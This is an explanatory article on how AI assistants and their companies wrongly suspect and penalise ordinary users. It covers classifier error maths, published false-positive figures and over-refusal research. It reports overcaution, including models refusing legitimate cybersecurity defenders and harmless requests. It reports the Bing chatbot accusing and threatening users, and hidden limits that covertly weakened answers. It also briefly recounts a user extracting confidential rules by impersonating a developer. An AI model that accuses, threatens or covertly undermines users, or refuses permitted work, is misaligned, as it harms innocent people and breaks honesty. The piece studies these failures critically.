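# Wrongful punishment of ordinary users whom AI systems mistake for exploiters

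## When an assistant's response becomes a punishment

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude decline some requests, and the companies that run them warn, restrict or ban users they suspect of misuse. Some of these suspicions are mistaken, so someone who asks an awkward question for an ordinary reason may lose help, access or their account over misuse they never attempted.

An early case dates from February 2023, days after Microsoft announced a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. A user asked where the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet, correctly giving the date as 12 February 2023 but treating December 2022 as still to come. When the user objected, it insisted that the year was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone might have a virus. Willison (2023) reproduced the exchange in *Bing*. When the user claimed good intentions,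 the chatbot replied, "You have only shown me bad intention towards me at all times." Another line, "You have not been a good user", became the best-known part. The chatbot gave the user three options: admit the mistake and apologise, stop arguing, or start a new conversation "with a better attitude". The interface offered the apology as a button, and the chatbot said it would end the conversation itself if the user did none of these.

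The evidence consists of screenshots that the user posted on Reddit. Willison considered whether they were a prank but decided they weren't, because the replies were consistent with other people's transcripts. Pringle (2023), in *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*, asked Microsoft about the messages. A spokesperson did not dispute them and said the company expected mistakes during a preview. In *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft blamed long sessions, saying that after 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its designed tone. The model alone generated the accusation, and nobody at Microsoft had reached a view about this user.

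An exploiter is a user who knowingly takes advantage of an assistant's cooperativeness to abuse it, evade its rules or harm others. A penalty is a burden that falls on a user, beyond the refusal of the request at hand, because of what the assistant or its company believes the user did or intended. A penalty is wrongful if the user was not an exploiter. The person asking for film times was wrongfully penalized. The scolding and ultimatum were trivial, but they were based on a false belief about the person's intentions.

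Marvin von Hagen, another Bing user from the same days, is a less clear case. Von Hagen, a student in Munich, had extracted the chatbot's confidential rules by posing as a developer at OpenAI. When von Hagen later asked for its opinion of him, the chatbot called him a potential threat, said "I will not harm you unless you harm me first" and threatened to report him to the authorities, in a reply that Willison also reproduced. The threat was probably empty, since the leaked rules confined the chatbot's actions to the chat box. Von Hagen had knowingly evaded the rules and so counts as an exploiter, though apparently a harmless one. Exploiters range from curious students to serious criminals, so identifying someone as an exploiter does not settle what response would be fair.

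Harm only in return for harm is a crude version of a rule that some people defend for cooperative AI in general. Their reasoning comes from game theory, the study of strategic choice. When the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, cooperation can last if each can penalize betrayal, whereas a party that always cooperates invites others to take advantage. Experiments have found that people exploit cooperative machines more readily than they exploit cooperative humans. If an assistant can only refuse politely, an abusive user loses nothing by trying again. Any misuse that eventually succeeds harms its victims, and honest users have to live with tighter rules for everyone. Defenders of the rule therefore want an assistant that starts out cooperative but can answer exploitation with a real penalty. Their argument assumes that the assistant can tell exploitation from a mere disagreement,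 such as a dispute about what year it is.

### Refusing, protecting and penalising

A bare refusal denies the user one answer and changes nothing else. It need not imply anything about the person. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave, says Claude should withhold serious help with biological weapons even from someone who is probably doing vaccine research, because helping the rare person who isn't could be catastrophic. It also says Claude should avoid needlessly assuming bad intent or lecturing people who did not ask for ethical guidance.

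A protective measure can go further than refusing one request without being a punishment. A company may block a whole subject, for example, and some versions of Claude can end an abusive conversation. A workable test is whether the reason for the response depends on this particular user being guilty. A block on dangerous biology is protective by this test, because it is justified as long as some of the people sending such requests are dangerous. Demanding an apology is a punishment, since there is no reason to demand one from a user who did nothing wrong.

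By that test, much of what frustrates innocent users is protection rather than punishment. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* states that the company launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that many legitimate users would be diverted to a weaker model. The queries were blocked by classifiers, which are models that score a message, conversation or account for signs of misuse. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice of an extra check does not in itself mean the company has found a violation. A biologist who loses a week's work to such a block suffers a real loss and may not care what it is called. But the remedy is a more accurate classifier or a route to verified access, whereas someone under a penalty also needs a way to clear their name.

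Protection is harder to distinguish from punishment when a refusal affects later answers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that when a classifier flags certain requests to Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, the app notifies the user, runs the request on a less capable model, and keeps that model selected for the rest of the conversation. Even harmless later questions go to the weaker model unless the user switches back, and the switch back may not last if the flagged text is still in the conversation. This burdens the user beyond the refusal itself. But the trigger can be a file, a search result or a stored memory that the user never typed, so the reason can hardly be the user's guilt, and the measure is a clumsy form of protection.

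An assistant's response starts to become a punishment when it depends on the user's record. Anthropic says it is factoring in "account trust signals", which it presents as a way to block fewer legitimate requests; a user with a poor record presumably benefits less. In June 2026 OpenAI told users that extra checks could depend on recent activity on their account, and that some versions of its products might display a message about "multiple flags" in their conversations. The company has since revised that wording. Under such a rule, two people can send the same message and be treated differently because the system earlier suspected one of them of misuse.

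A model can produce the same effect inside a single conversation. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to be more cautious on related tasks after a user has clearly shown malicious intent. If someone says they plan to break into a neighbour's house, Claude can protect the neighbour by being wary of a later question about locks. Deliberately writing the same person a poor cover letter would punish them without protecting anyone, because a good letter wouldn't help them break in.

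At launch, Fable 5 also had hidden limits on help with building frontier language models, including the infrastructure for training them. Users whose work was flagged by classifiers got no notice and were not switched to another model. According to the original text, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness by means such as altering the prompt or steering the model's internal processing. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that researchers and developers protested within hours, some calling it secret sabotage, and that Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, now describes a visible switch to an Opus model in the company's apps and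 a refusal with a stated reason for developers.

Strictly speaking, the hidden version was not a penalty either. The classifiers picked out a topic, and Anthropic's stated worry was about speeding up AI development as a whole, although it also mentioned the actors "most willing to violate" its terms. For an innocent user, it was still worse than an open refusal, because someone who doesn't know that an answer was weakened may build on it instead of going elsewhere, and won't know there is a mistake to report. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should never secretly weaken an answer on its own initiative. It may keep its reasons to itself, but it should be open about not helping.

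Billing is a smaller matter but a clearer one. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model produces any output, and says the purpose is to disrupt "coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge applies to blocks over biology, frontier model development and distillation (attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning), the categories where the company says its false positives were rarest as of September 2026. It does not charge for early blocks in other categories, including cybersecurity. Because the charge is meant to make suspected attackers pay, it narrowly counts as a penalty, and an innocent user whom the classifier misreads pays a small fine.

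### Responses in order of cost

The table lists the responses available to companies and models, roughly in order of how severely they affect the user. The last column matters when a response is mistaken, because a model's misreading, a classifier's error and a company's decision have different causes and remedies.

| Response | What the user loses | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One refusal | The answer to that request | The model, or a classifier that blocks the request first |
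| Warning | Peace of mind, and perhaps a clean record | The company, often on automated flags; a model can also scold in its reply |
| Stricter filters | Some further messages, for a period | The company applies them to the user; a classifier then judges each message |
| Reduced help | Quality, for one answer or many | A classifier, under company rules; a model can also hold back |
| Ending the conversation | The thread and its context | The model |
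| Suspension | Access for a time | The company, through automated thresholds, human review or both |
| Permanent ban | The account | The company |
| Report to outsiders | Privacy, and possibly much more | The company |

Even a mild-looking warning gives an innocent user nothing to correct if it does not identify the activity that prompted it. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says the company sends warnings when it believes a user's prompts violate its policy; for developers who use its API, warnings depend on thresholds across the whole account. In an unverified complaint on OpenAI's community forum, *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a paying user reported that the message did not identify the activity behind it.

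Anthropic says in *Our Approach to User Safety* that it may temporarily make its detection models more sensitive for users who repeatedly violate its policies, and lift the setting after a period with few or no violations. It also acknowledges that the system makes mistakes. A more sensitive filter will flag more harmless messages as well as more harmful ones. If those extra flags count as violations, a wrongly suspected user could find it harder to get the setting lifted than it was to trigger it.

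Reduced help can apply to a whole account or to a single request. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early 2026, its classifiers sent suspicious cybersecurity traffic to an older model, and affected accounts could regain the newer one by joining a verified-access programme. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledged that legitimate work would sometimes trigger the system and announced a plan to replace account-level checks with request-level checks in most cases. This change would move away from punishment, because a request-level check depends only on what the user wants now.

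Suspension can affect people whom nobody suspects. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a business that builds on OpenAI's models can attach a separate identifier to each of its users. OpenAI may then cut off only the user in question, after human review and warnings. Without those identifiers, it may temporarily cut off the entire organisation. Anthropic can also put an organisation on hold while individual members' own accounts remain in good standing. Members who did nothing are then penalised for what the company believes a colleague did, so this belongs with wrongful penalties even when the company is right about the colleague.

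The companies decide whether to ban users or report them to outside organizations. Anthropic bans users for repeated violations of its usage policy, but also for opening an account from an unsupported location, so a ban is not always an accusation of abuse. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists severity, legal requirements and past violations among the factors in choosing between a warning, a restriction and termination. Anthropic's *Platform Security* records reports of content to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation cases. After making such a report, the company no longer controls what happens to the user.

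### The same request, five times

Suppose an assistant refuses a request and the user keeps sending it, five times in all, in short imperative sentences like "Give me the steps" and "Send the steps." The user doesn't explain or apologize.

The user may be probing for a weakness. A language model's replies vary between attempts, so a request that fails four times can succeed on the fifth, and attackers know this. Or the user may be writing in a second language and may have mistaken a long, courteous refusal for an invitation to ask more plainly. Many language learners can manage only short commands. Or the user may be autistic and want a literal reason, which "I can't help with that" does not provide and which Anthropic's constitution lets Claude withhold.

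Repeated attempts are weak evidence that a user is hostile, partly because the companies recommend something close to that. OpenAI advises people whose allowed requests are blocked to try again with a narrower scope, and Anthropic suggests editing the message and retrying. A user who follows this advice badly, changing a word or two each time, produces a message history much like an attacker's.

Five refusals in a row may be irritating, but they are not a penalty. The penalty begins if the sixth reply accuses the user of manipulation, if the model ends the conversation because it has concluded the user is acting in bad faith, or if the attempts count towards stricter filters or a suspension. Whether that penalty is wrongful depends on which of the three readings is correct, and those who might impose it have different evidence. The model has the wording of the whole exchange. A classifier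 may reduce each message to a score, and a company that counts flags on an account may record five violations when one person misunderstood one refusal.

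## How many of the people flagged are innocent

A company that counts flags on an account, as in the case of the five repeated requests, needs to know how often a flag is right. If exploiters are rare, even a very accurate classifier can flag more innocent people than guilty ones, because it checks so many more innocent people.

Three numbers determine the wrongful share, which is the share of flagged users who are innocent. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of innocent users whom the system flags. The detection rate, d, is the share of exploiters whom it flags. The base rate, b, is the share of all users who are exploiters. People easily confuse the wrongful share, which is a fraction of flagged users, with the false-positive rate, which is a fraction of innocent users, because either could be described as "how often the system gets it wrong".

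Innocent users make up 1 − b of the population and the system flags a fraction f of them, so innocent people with a flag are f(1 − b) of all users. Exploiters with a flag are d × b of all users. Dividing the innocent flags by all the flags gives a version of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

wrongful share = f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + d × b)

Suppose an assistant has 1,000,000 users, 1% of whom are exploiters, and the system flags 90% of the exploiters and 1% of everyone else. It flags 9,000 exploiters and 9,900 innocent users, so 52% of the people flagged are innocent. If it flagged only 0.1% of innocent users, it would flag 990 of them, and the innocent share would fall to about 10%. Catching every exploiter while still flagging 1% of innocent users would only lower the share from 52% to about 50%.

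The table gives the wrongful share of flags for other base rates, with the detection rate fixed at 90%. Roughly half of all flags are wrong when the false-positive rate about equals the base rate.

| Base rate | 1% of innocent users flagged | 0.1% flagged | 0.01% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 11% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 52% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 53% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 92% | 53% |

Estimates of the real base rate differ widely. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict misconduct by AI models, uses a figure from earlier research that roughly 8% of real-world queries are malicious. According to Cisco's *Consistent security model deployment with FPR calibration*, attacks usually make up less than 0.1% of traffic. The two figures measure different things, and neither is a share of users. A single exploiter might send 500 malicious messages, so the base rate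 among users could be well below the rate among messages.

A detector that looks acceptable at one base rate can be useless at another. *PreAct-Bench* counts a monitor as informative only if it misses no more than 25% of real cases and at least 70% of its flags are right, assuming a base rate of 8%. A monitor that barely met this standard would have a false-positive rate of about 2.8%. If only 1% of the people it monitored were exploiters, 79% of its flags would be wrong.

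### One error in a thousand, many times over

The calculation so far covers one check per user, but a system that checks every conversation has many chances to flag an innocent user. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent conversations, and these errors are independent. The chance that an innocent user gets through 300 conversations without a flag is then 0.999 to the power of 300, or 74%. The other 26% would be flagged at least once in less than a year of daily use. In the population of a million, that is about 257,000 innocent people. Penalising everyone with a flag would punish at least 25 innocent users for each exploiter.

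Waiting for several flags before punishing a user would help if errors were independent. Only about 0.36% of innocent users, or around 3,600 people, would then collect three or more flags in 300 conversations.

But a user's false positives are not independent, because people tend to bring the same work, interests and way of writing to every conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested Anthropic classifiers meant to block help with chemical weapons. They wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, which is written at graduate level. At these rates, a research chemist could have about one question in four wrongly blocked, far more than a school pupil would.

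Claude Fable 5 had a similar pattern at its launch. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. But *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reported that the model's score on the hardest GPQA questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the testing firm Vals AI counted refusals as failures. The safeguards must therefore have blocked at least 37% of those questions. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic tells people doing cybersecurity work to expect high rates of switching to a weaker model, and does not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research.

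Affected traffic can be even more concentrated when measured by organisation. Anthropic expected most of the traffic affected by Fable 5's hidden limits to come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*.

The systems themselves add to the clustering, through flagged text that stays in a conversation and Anthropic's more sensitive filters for repeat violators.

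Suppose, as an extreme case, that every error falls on 1% of innocent users, and the system flags 10% of their conversations. The average error is still 0.1% per conversation. Now only 1% of innocent users ever receive a flag, instead of 26%, but each of them receives about 30 in 300 conversations, and those flags may all come from the same misunderstanding. A three-flag rule protects almost none of these users. It would penalise about 9,900 innocent people, nearly three times as many as if errors were independent.

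### How sure to be before imposing a penalty

A company can reduce wrongful penalties by raising its threshold, the level of suspicion at which it acts, but it will then miss more exploiters. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is.

Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that a particular user is an exploiter. A penalty is wrongful with probability 1 − p, and holding back misses an exploiter with probability p. If a wrongful penalty is k times as bad as a missed exploiter, a penalty has the lower expected cost only when k(1 − p) is less than p. Rearranging gives the threshold:

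penalise only if p > k / (k + 1)

If a wrongful penalty is ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold for punishing someone is a 10/11 chance that they are guilty, or about 91%. The English jurist William Blackstone used the same ratio in the 1760s, when he wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. He had criminal punishment in mind, and ten is probably too high for a mild warning. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. For a ban that takes away someone's livelihood, a ratio of 100 might be fair, which gives a threshold of about 99%.

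When few users are exploiters, it takes strong evidence to raise the probability of guilt to the 91% threshold. If 1% of users are exploiters, the odds that a given user is one are 1 to 99, and the threshold requires odds of 10 to 1. The evidence must therefore be about 990 times more likely to come from an exploiter than from an innocent user. In the main example, the system flags 90% of exploiters and 1% of innocent users, so a flag is only 90 times more likely for an exploiter, and the probability of guilt is 48%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% makes a flag 900 times more likely for an exploiter and raises the probability to just over 90%, still slightly below the threshold.

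Behaviour that merely looks suspicious is not nearly enough to show that a user is an exploiter. Suppose 1% of users are exploiters, and half of them would send a refused request five times, as would one in twenty innocent users. Exploiters are then ten times as likely as innocent users to do this, but a user who does it still has only about a 9% chance of being an exploiter.

If two classifiers make their mistakes independently, and each is 90 times more likely to flag an exploiter than an innocent user, then an exploiter is 8,100 times more likely than an innocent user to be flagged by both, which is well above what the threshold requires. The second flag adds little or nothing if both classifiers wrongly flag the same innocent people.

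*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system at Anthropic that applies this idea. A probe that takes little compute reads the assistant's internal activations during every exchange and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, but the full system refused only 0.05% of queries, so more than 99% of what the probe flagged was not refused. The scores of the probe and the classifier were less correlated than the scores of two separate classifiers. But the researchers measured that correlation on attack attempts, so it does not show that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes about innocent users.

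Developers often start from a limit on false positives rather than by weighing the harm of each kind of error. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while adding no more than 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, with looser limits on two other sets of prompts. This is sensible for a filter that blocks single requests, but it does not limit the share of flagged users who are innocent, which also depends on how many exploiters there are. A company that reused the filter's flags as grounds for bans would need to calculate that share separately.

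### When a miss could be catastrophic

Some missed exploiters could do far more damage than any wrongful ban. Anthropic gave this reason for Fable 5's initial block on biology, where misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the general method, a "safety margin" in which Anthropic deliberately has its classifiers block requests that are probably harmless. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A further update in June 2026 caused more false alarms in routine coding and debugging.

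If a missed exploiter is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful penalty, k in the threshold formula is 0.001 and the threshold falls from 91% to about 0.1%. But with a base rate of 1%, every user's probability of being an exploiter is above that threshold before they type anything, so the rule would penalise everyone.

The 1% includes every kind of exploiter, such as the student who extracted Bing's confidential rules, and hardly any of them could cause a catastrophe. Suppose one user in a million could. Raising the probability from one in a million to 0.1% would take evidence about 1,000 times more likely to come from such a person than from anyone else. That is about as strong as the evidence required in the ordinary case, because the rarity of the danger offsets its severity. Even then, 999 out of 1,000 people exactly at the 0.1% threshold would be innocent.

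The calculation also assumes that a penalty is the only way to prevent the harm. If the assistant has already refused to help, or a classifier has blocked the answer, not penalising the user allows only the harm that the refusal or block fails to stop. Suppose a block prevents 99.99% of a harm that is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful penalty. The remaining harm is a tenth as bad as the penalty, so the threshold for penalising is back at 91%. If the block prevents only 99%, the remaining harm is ten times as bad and the threshold is 9%.

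So the possibility of catastrophe is a good argument for blocking dangerous requests on slight suspicion. It supports penalties on slight suspicion only to the extent that dangerous requests get past the blocks, and some do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that accounts reaching certain risk levels in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity may undergo deeper automated review and, in some cases, manual review. Gathering more evidence in this way makes sense when the probability of guilt is 9%, meaning that about nine in ten suspects are innocent. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in fields where the same knowledge serves both attack and defence.

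### Published error rates

Anthropic and OpenAI published several figures in 2025 and 2026 for classifiers they had deployed or tested on real traffic. The figures measure different things, and most are not false-positive rates in the sense used here.

| Source | Figure | Denominator | Who labelled the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, January 2025 | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | No labels; the figure counts all added refusals |
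| Cunningham and colleagues, January 2026 | 0.05% refused | All queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a one-month trial | No labels; the figure counts all refusals |
| Anthropic on Fable 5, June 2026 | Safeguards triggered in under 5% | Sessions, across all the model's classifiers | No labels; the figure counts all triggers |
| Anthropic on Fable 5, August 2026 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Biology fallbacks before the update | Anthropic, by rewriting its rules on what to block |
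| OpenAI on GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Detection rates of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity | A deliberately difficult set of high-risk examples | Subject experts and OpenAI staff |

If Cunningham and colleagues' system refused 0.05% of all queries, its false-positive rate, meaning the share of innocent queries it refused, cannot be much higher than 0.05%. But the share of refusals that were mistakes could be almost anything. Out of a million queries, the system would refuse 500. If 100 of the million were real attempts to get help with weapons and the system caught 90 of them, the other 410 refusals, or 82%, were mistakes. If there were 500 real attempts and it caught 450, only 10% of the refusals were mistakes. Someone would have to read a sample of the refused queries to estimate the actual share.

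Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the same research, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", although the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The summary also calls it an 87% drop from the earlier 0.38%. That comparison is shaky because the earlier figure is a share of conversations, and a conversation with twenty queries has twenty chances to trigger a refusal. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the earlier design by query, it refused 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop to 0.05% about a third.

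The earlier figure also rests on few cases. An increase of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is 19 conversations, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the increase was not statistically significant. With a different set of rules, Sharma and colleagues estimated a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic, more than four times as high. By Cisco's rule of thumb, measuring a false-positive rate p to within half its value takes about 16/p innocent examples, so a rate of 0.05% would require about 32,000 examples that someone has confirmed to be innocent.

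Even carefully labelled false positives may not show how many innocent people were flagged. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Anthropic intends to block much professional virology, so a virologist flagged while developing a vaccine counts as a correct flag. The 85% fall in biology fallbacks has the same limit. It suggests that most of the original blocks were unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard, but the company still blocks research that could serve either medicine or weapons, and does not count the innocent researchers it blocks as errors.

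A system's false-positive rate can depend as much on what counts as a flag as on what counts as an error. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested a system that screens for malicious instructions hidden in the material an assistant reads. For a single test run, the false-positive rate was 11.70% under one way of counting decisions and 1.51% under another, while the detection rate went from 94.77% to 0.80%. The system sent 68.5% of all traffic to a human reviewer, so the rates depend heavily on whether a referral counts as a flag. Anthropic's two-stage system has the same ambiguity, since its rate could be given as 5.5% or 0.05%. The smaller figure better reflects the burden on users, because they lose nothing when a second automated check clears them.

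OpenAI's detection rates have clearer labels than most of the other figures, but they cover only dangerous material. The company reports that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and acknowledges that this can cause friction for legitimate users. It gives no false-positive rate for the monitor, so the effect on those users is unknown. OpenAI does report that in testing, Sol itself refused 1.1% of harmless advanced-biology requests, down from 8.3% for GPT-5.5. That is encouraging, but the figures leave out the blocks that the separate monitor adds.

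All of these rates are shares of queries, conversations, sessions or test examples. Converting them into a number of wrongly suspected people would require knowing how the errors are spread across users and how many flags trigger a penalty. Counts of bans and successful appeals do concern whole accounts, but they miss mistakes that users don't appeal.

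## How models infer bad faith, and how training shifts the inference

When an AI system wrongly suspects a user, something in the text usually suggested bad faith, meaning that the user knows they are misusing the assistant or is hiding what the answer is for. The text rarely establishes what a user knows or wants. A reader can tell from the request alone that instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous, whoever asks for them, but the purpose behind a request is much harder to judge. For example, a nurse and a poisoner might use exactly the same words to ask which common medicines are lethal together.

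Developers meet this problem when they label prompts for training and testing. An OpenAI paper, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), sorts prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use, meaning apparently legitimate but open to misuse. It says intent can be "relatively subjective" and gives the example "exploit this buffer overflow". A buffer overflow is a programming error that lets data spill past the memory set aside for it. Security staff exploit such errors to prove that they need fixing, and intruders exploit them to break in. The paper also says that its intent classifier leans towards the harsher label and marks some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. Its proposed training method judges whether the answer is safe, so the user's motive matters less. This method helps in deciding what to put in an answer, but it can't justify penalising the user.

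The same behaviour can also mean different things depending on the assistant's purpose. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) takes that purpose into account when it separates innocent but unrelated requests from deliberate repurposing and outright attacks. Two people might ask an airline's chatbot to fix a computer program in the same words, one knowingly using a model that the airline pays for and the other unaware of what the chatbot is for. The researchers could label their test cases because they chose each label before a model wrote the text, which nobody can do for a real user's request.

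### The usual cues

Models and companies therefore have to rely on signs that exploiters and innocent users share. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on two of these signs, alarming words and claims of authority. They analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Defenders have to name the attacks they face, but the models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

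The words themselves may not have caused the whole difference, because students probably used them more in some tasks than in others. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing its weaknesses) and none about reading logs. Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals well from a numerical summary of each prompt's overall meaning, but only slightly better than chance from the presence of alarming words or claims of authority. The models seem to have reacted to how closely a request resembled an attack, regardless of who made it.

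Claims of authority made refusal more likely. Models refused students who mentioned the defending team or the sanctioned competition 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for those who did not. When the researchers rewrote the requests without the claim, the rate fell to 13.7%. Among requests that contained alarming words, models refused 50% of those with a claim of authority and 28.7% of those without one. Attackers do invent credentials, and Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with trickery. But honest professionals mention their job because it is the most relevant fact they have. The models dated from 2024, and the researchers counted vague advice as refusal, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants. Users still cannot prove their job in an ordinary chat message, though, and a model that treats the attempt as suspicious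 penalises honest users for explaining who they are.

Bluntness is even weaker evidence of bad faith. People are curt because they are in a hurry, because the last answer was useless, or because they are used to typing commands. A model may still connect manner with motive. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) examined a language model's internal estimates of its user. The model's estimate of whether the user's manner was hostile or conversational was closely aligned with its estimate of whether their intent was adversarial or benign, and the intent estimate predicted whether the model would refuse. When the researchers shifted the intent estimate towards benign, the model refused the same requests considerably less often. The experiment used harmful requests, so it does not show how often rude but innocent users lose help this way. It does suggest that a model's estimates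 of tone and intent may be hard to separate.

Users may innocently repeat a request because AI companies advise them to rephrase and try again. The changes between attempts are better evidence of intent than the number of attempts. A user who narrows the request or explains its purpose is following the companies' advice. Replacing the name of a chemical with a code word is harder to excuse, although the user may only be curious whether the trick works.

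Heavy use is a cue mainly for the company, since the model often has little information beyond the current conversation. Thousands of requests a day could come from someone running a fraud or copying a model's abilities, but also from a small business sharing one account, a researcher working through a data set, or a lonely person who talks to an assistant for hours. The number of flags on an account also partly reflects how much someone uses the product.

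Several cues together can look much more damning than they are. A security engineer dealing with a break-in at three in the morning is likely to use alarming words, mention their role, write curtly and try again when refused. Because all four stem from the break-in, counting them as separate evidence would exaggerate the case against the engineer, just as it would be wrong to treat agreement between two classifiers as independent confirmation when they share their mistakes.

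A model that wrongly infers bad faith may also express that judgment in its refusal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified the reasons given for each refusal. A refusal can cite the model's own inability, its developer's rules or the wrongness of the request. Most of the models relied on moral reasons, which place the fault with the user. That may be fair for harmful prompts, the only kind in the study, but the same wording falsely accuses a user whose request was innocent.

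*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who use language models for mental-health support, found that users felt insulted and watched when a model misread their intentions as risky or malicious. They understood why safeguards exist and wanted a chance to explain. One mental-health professional contrasted a model's refusal to tell someone where to find methamphetamine with clinical practice, where the need behind such a question matters.

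### Harmless requests in alarming words

Tests of excessive refusal measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, a user might ask how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used safe prompts from two well-known collections, 214 from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench. The OR-Bench prompts covered ten sensitive categories. A second model labelled each reply as an answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and both kinds of refusal counted against the tested model.

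Researchers can also generate alarming versions of harmless requests automatically. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) combined 1,500 plain requests with 52 ways of making a harmless request more likely to trigger a refusal. Their program then searched for combinations that a given model handled properly about half the time, because prompts that a model always or never refuses are little help in locating its limit. They counted a clarifying question as an appropriate reply, which is sensible because an innocent user can supply the missing fact in a few seconds.

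Current models do well on the older tests and much worse on some newer ones. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on several prompt collections in August 2026. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest prompts, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of prompts from the newer FalseReject collection. Developers have had years to train against XSTest and similar prompts, so low refusal rates there may not carry over to unfamiliar wording.

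Both ranges come from deliberately difficult prompts, so neither estimates everyday error rates. For a rough comparison with ordinary use, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that three openly available models refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 English prompts from WildChat. The prompts exclude those marked as toxic, but some of the rest may still have deserved a refusal, which would make the rate of mistaken refusals lower by an unknown amount.

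Jordan recorded blocks by the providers' classifiers separately from refusals by the models. Otherwise, a tester could attribute suspicion to a model that never processed the request. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Anthropic's classifiers blocked almost every request from a medical diagnosis test before Fable 5 had generated any text, while Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 refused none. Those blocks show how broadly the classifiers covered biology at the time, but they aren't evidence of how Fable 5 judges people.

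Even a refusal by the model itself does not prove that it inferred bad intent, since it may treat the information as too dangerous for anyone. To isolate the effect of intent, a test has to change the purpose and keep the task the same. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 115 sets of prompts. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, matched for subject and level of detail, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. The tasks cover seven areas of harm, including fraud, privacy and dangerous substances. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, and four human annotators then reviewed them.

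The 20 models tested had little trouble with the clearly benign versions. The dual-use versions caused most of the failures, and the answers often depended on phrasing. On average, a model gave safe answers to all five wordings of a dual-use request in 53% of sets, unsafe answers to all five in 21%, and a mix of safe and unsafe answers in 25%.

The unsafe answers gave too much help, so they harmed no innocent user. But the wordings in a set have the same meaning and leave the user's purpose equally unclear, so a model whose answer changes between them is reacting to something other than intent. The safe answers also varied in usefulness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst safe answers within a set differed by 0.15 on average, and by 0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two honest people with the same question could get noticeably different help because they worded it differently.

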